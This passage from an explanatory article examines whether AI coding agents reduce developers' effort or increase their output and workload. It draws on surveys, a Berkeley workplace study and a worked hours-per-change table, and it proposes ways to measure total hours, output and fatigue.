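Atlassian's 2026 survey is only slightly more encouraging about friction, with 28% of developers noticing less of it than before AI, according to InfoQ. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so a company that surveys only its developers could miss some of the workload.

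Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a technology company with 200 employees from April to December 2025. Ye observed people at work and interviewed more than 40 of them. She told Counts that employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done and worked on several things at once. They also sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, often without anyone asking them to.

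Employees described excitement and momentum while using AI, but when they looked back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off. This suggests that a survey given just after a coding session could get more positive answers than one given at the end of a month. The software developer Simon Willison recognised the pattern in his own work and calls the productivity boost "exhausting" (Willison, 2026).

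Ye and Ranganathan studied only one company and had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change came from AI. A growing company might have become busier anyway. But their observations suggest how output and fatigue could rise together, and pull request counts would measure only the output.

### Separating less effort from more output

Companies often divide hours by output, but this ratio doesn't show whether people are working less or producing more. Suppose a developer completes four similar changes in a 40-hour week before adopting an agent.

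| | Before | Less effort | More output | More output, with colleagues' extra review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 40 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Changes completed | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Hours per change | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9.6 |

Each change takes eight hours in both the second and third columns of figures, but in one the developer has a day free and in the other the company gets an extra change. In the last column, colleagues spend eight more hours on review, which uses up most of the gain. A company therefore needs to record total hours and output separately, and to include the hours of everyone who works on a change.

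Output is the harder of the two to measure, because agents also change which tasks people do. In dotnet/runtime, 20% of the agent's issue-linked pull requests addressed issues more than two years old. Maintainers had agreed that these were worth fixing but had never prioritized them. Such fixes may be useful, but counting each as equal to an urgent one would exaggerate the gain. A company could avoid this by timing similar tasks with and without an agent, as long as it also counts reviewers' time.

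Hours alone also don't measure how demanding the work is. An hour spent supervising five agents may be more tiring than an hour of writing code, or less tiring if it replaces something tedious. A company could ask developers to rate their mental effort on the day they do the work and their exhaustion at the end of each month, starting before it introduces the agent. In a phased rollout, it could compare the answers with those from teams that don't have the agent yet. If output rises while total hours and both ratings stay level, the agent is probably helping developers produce more for the same effort.
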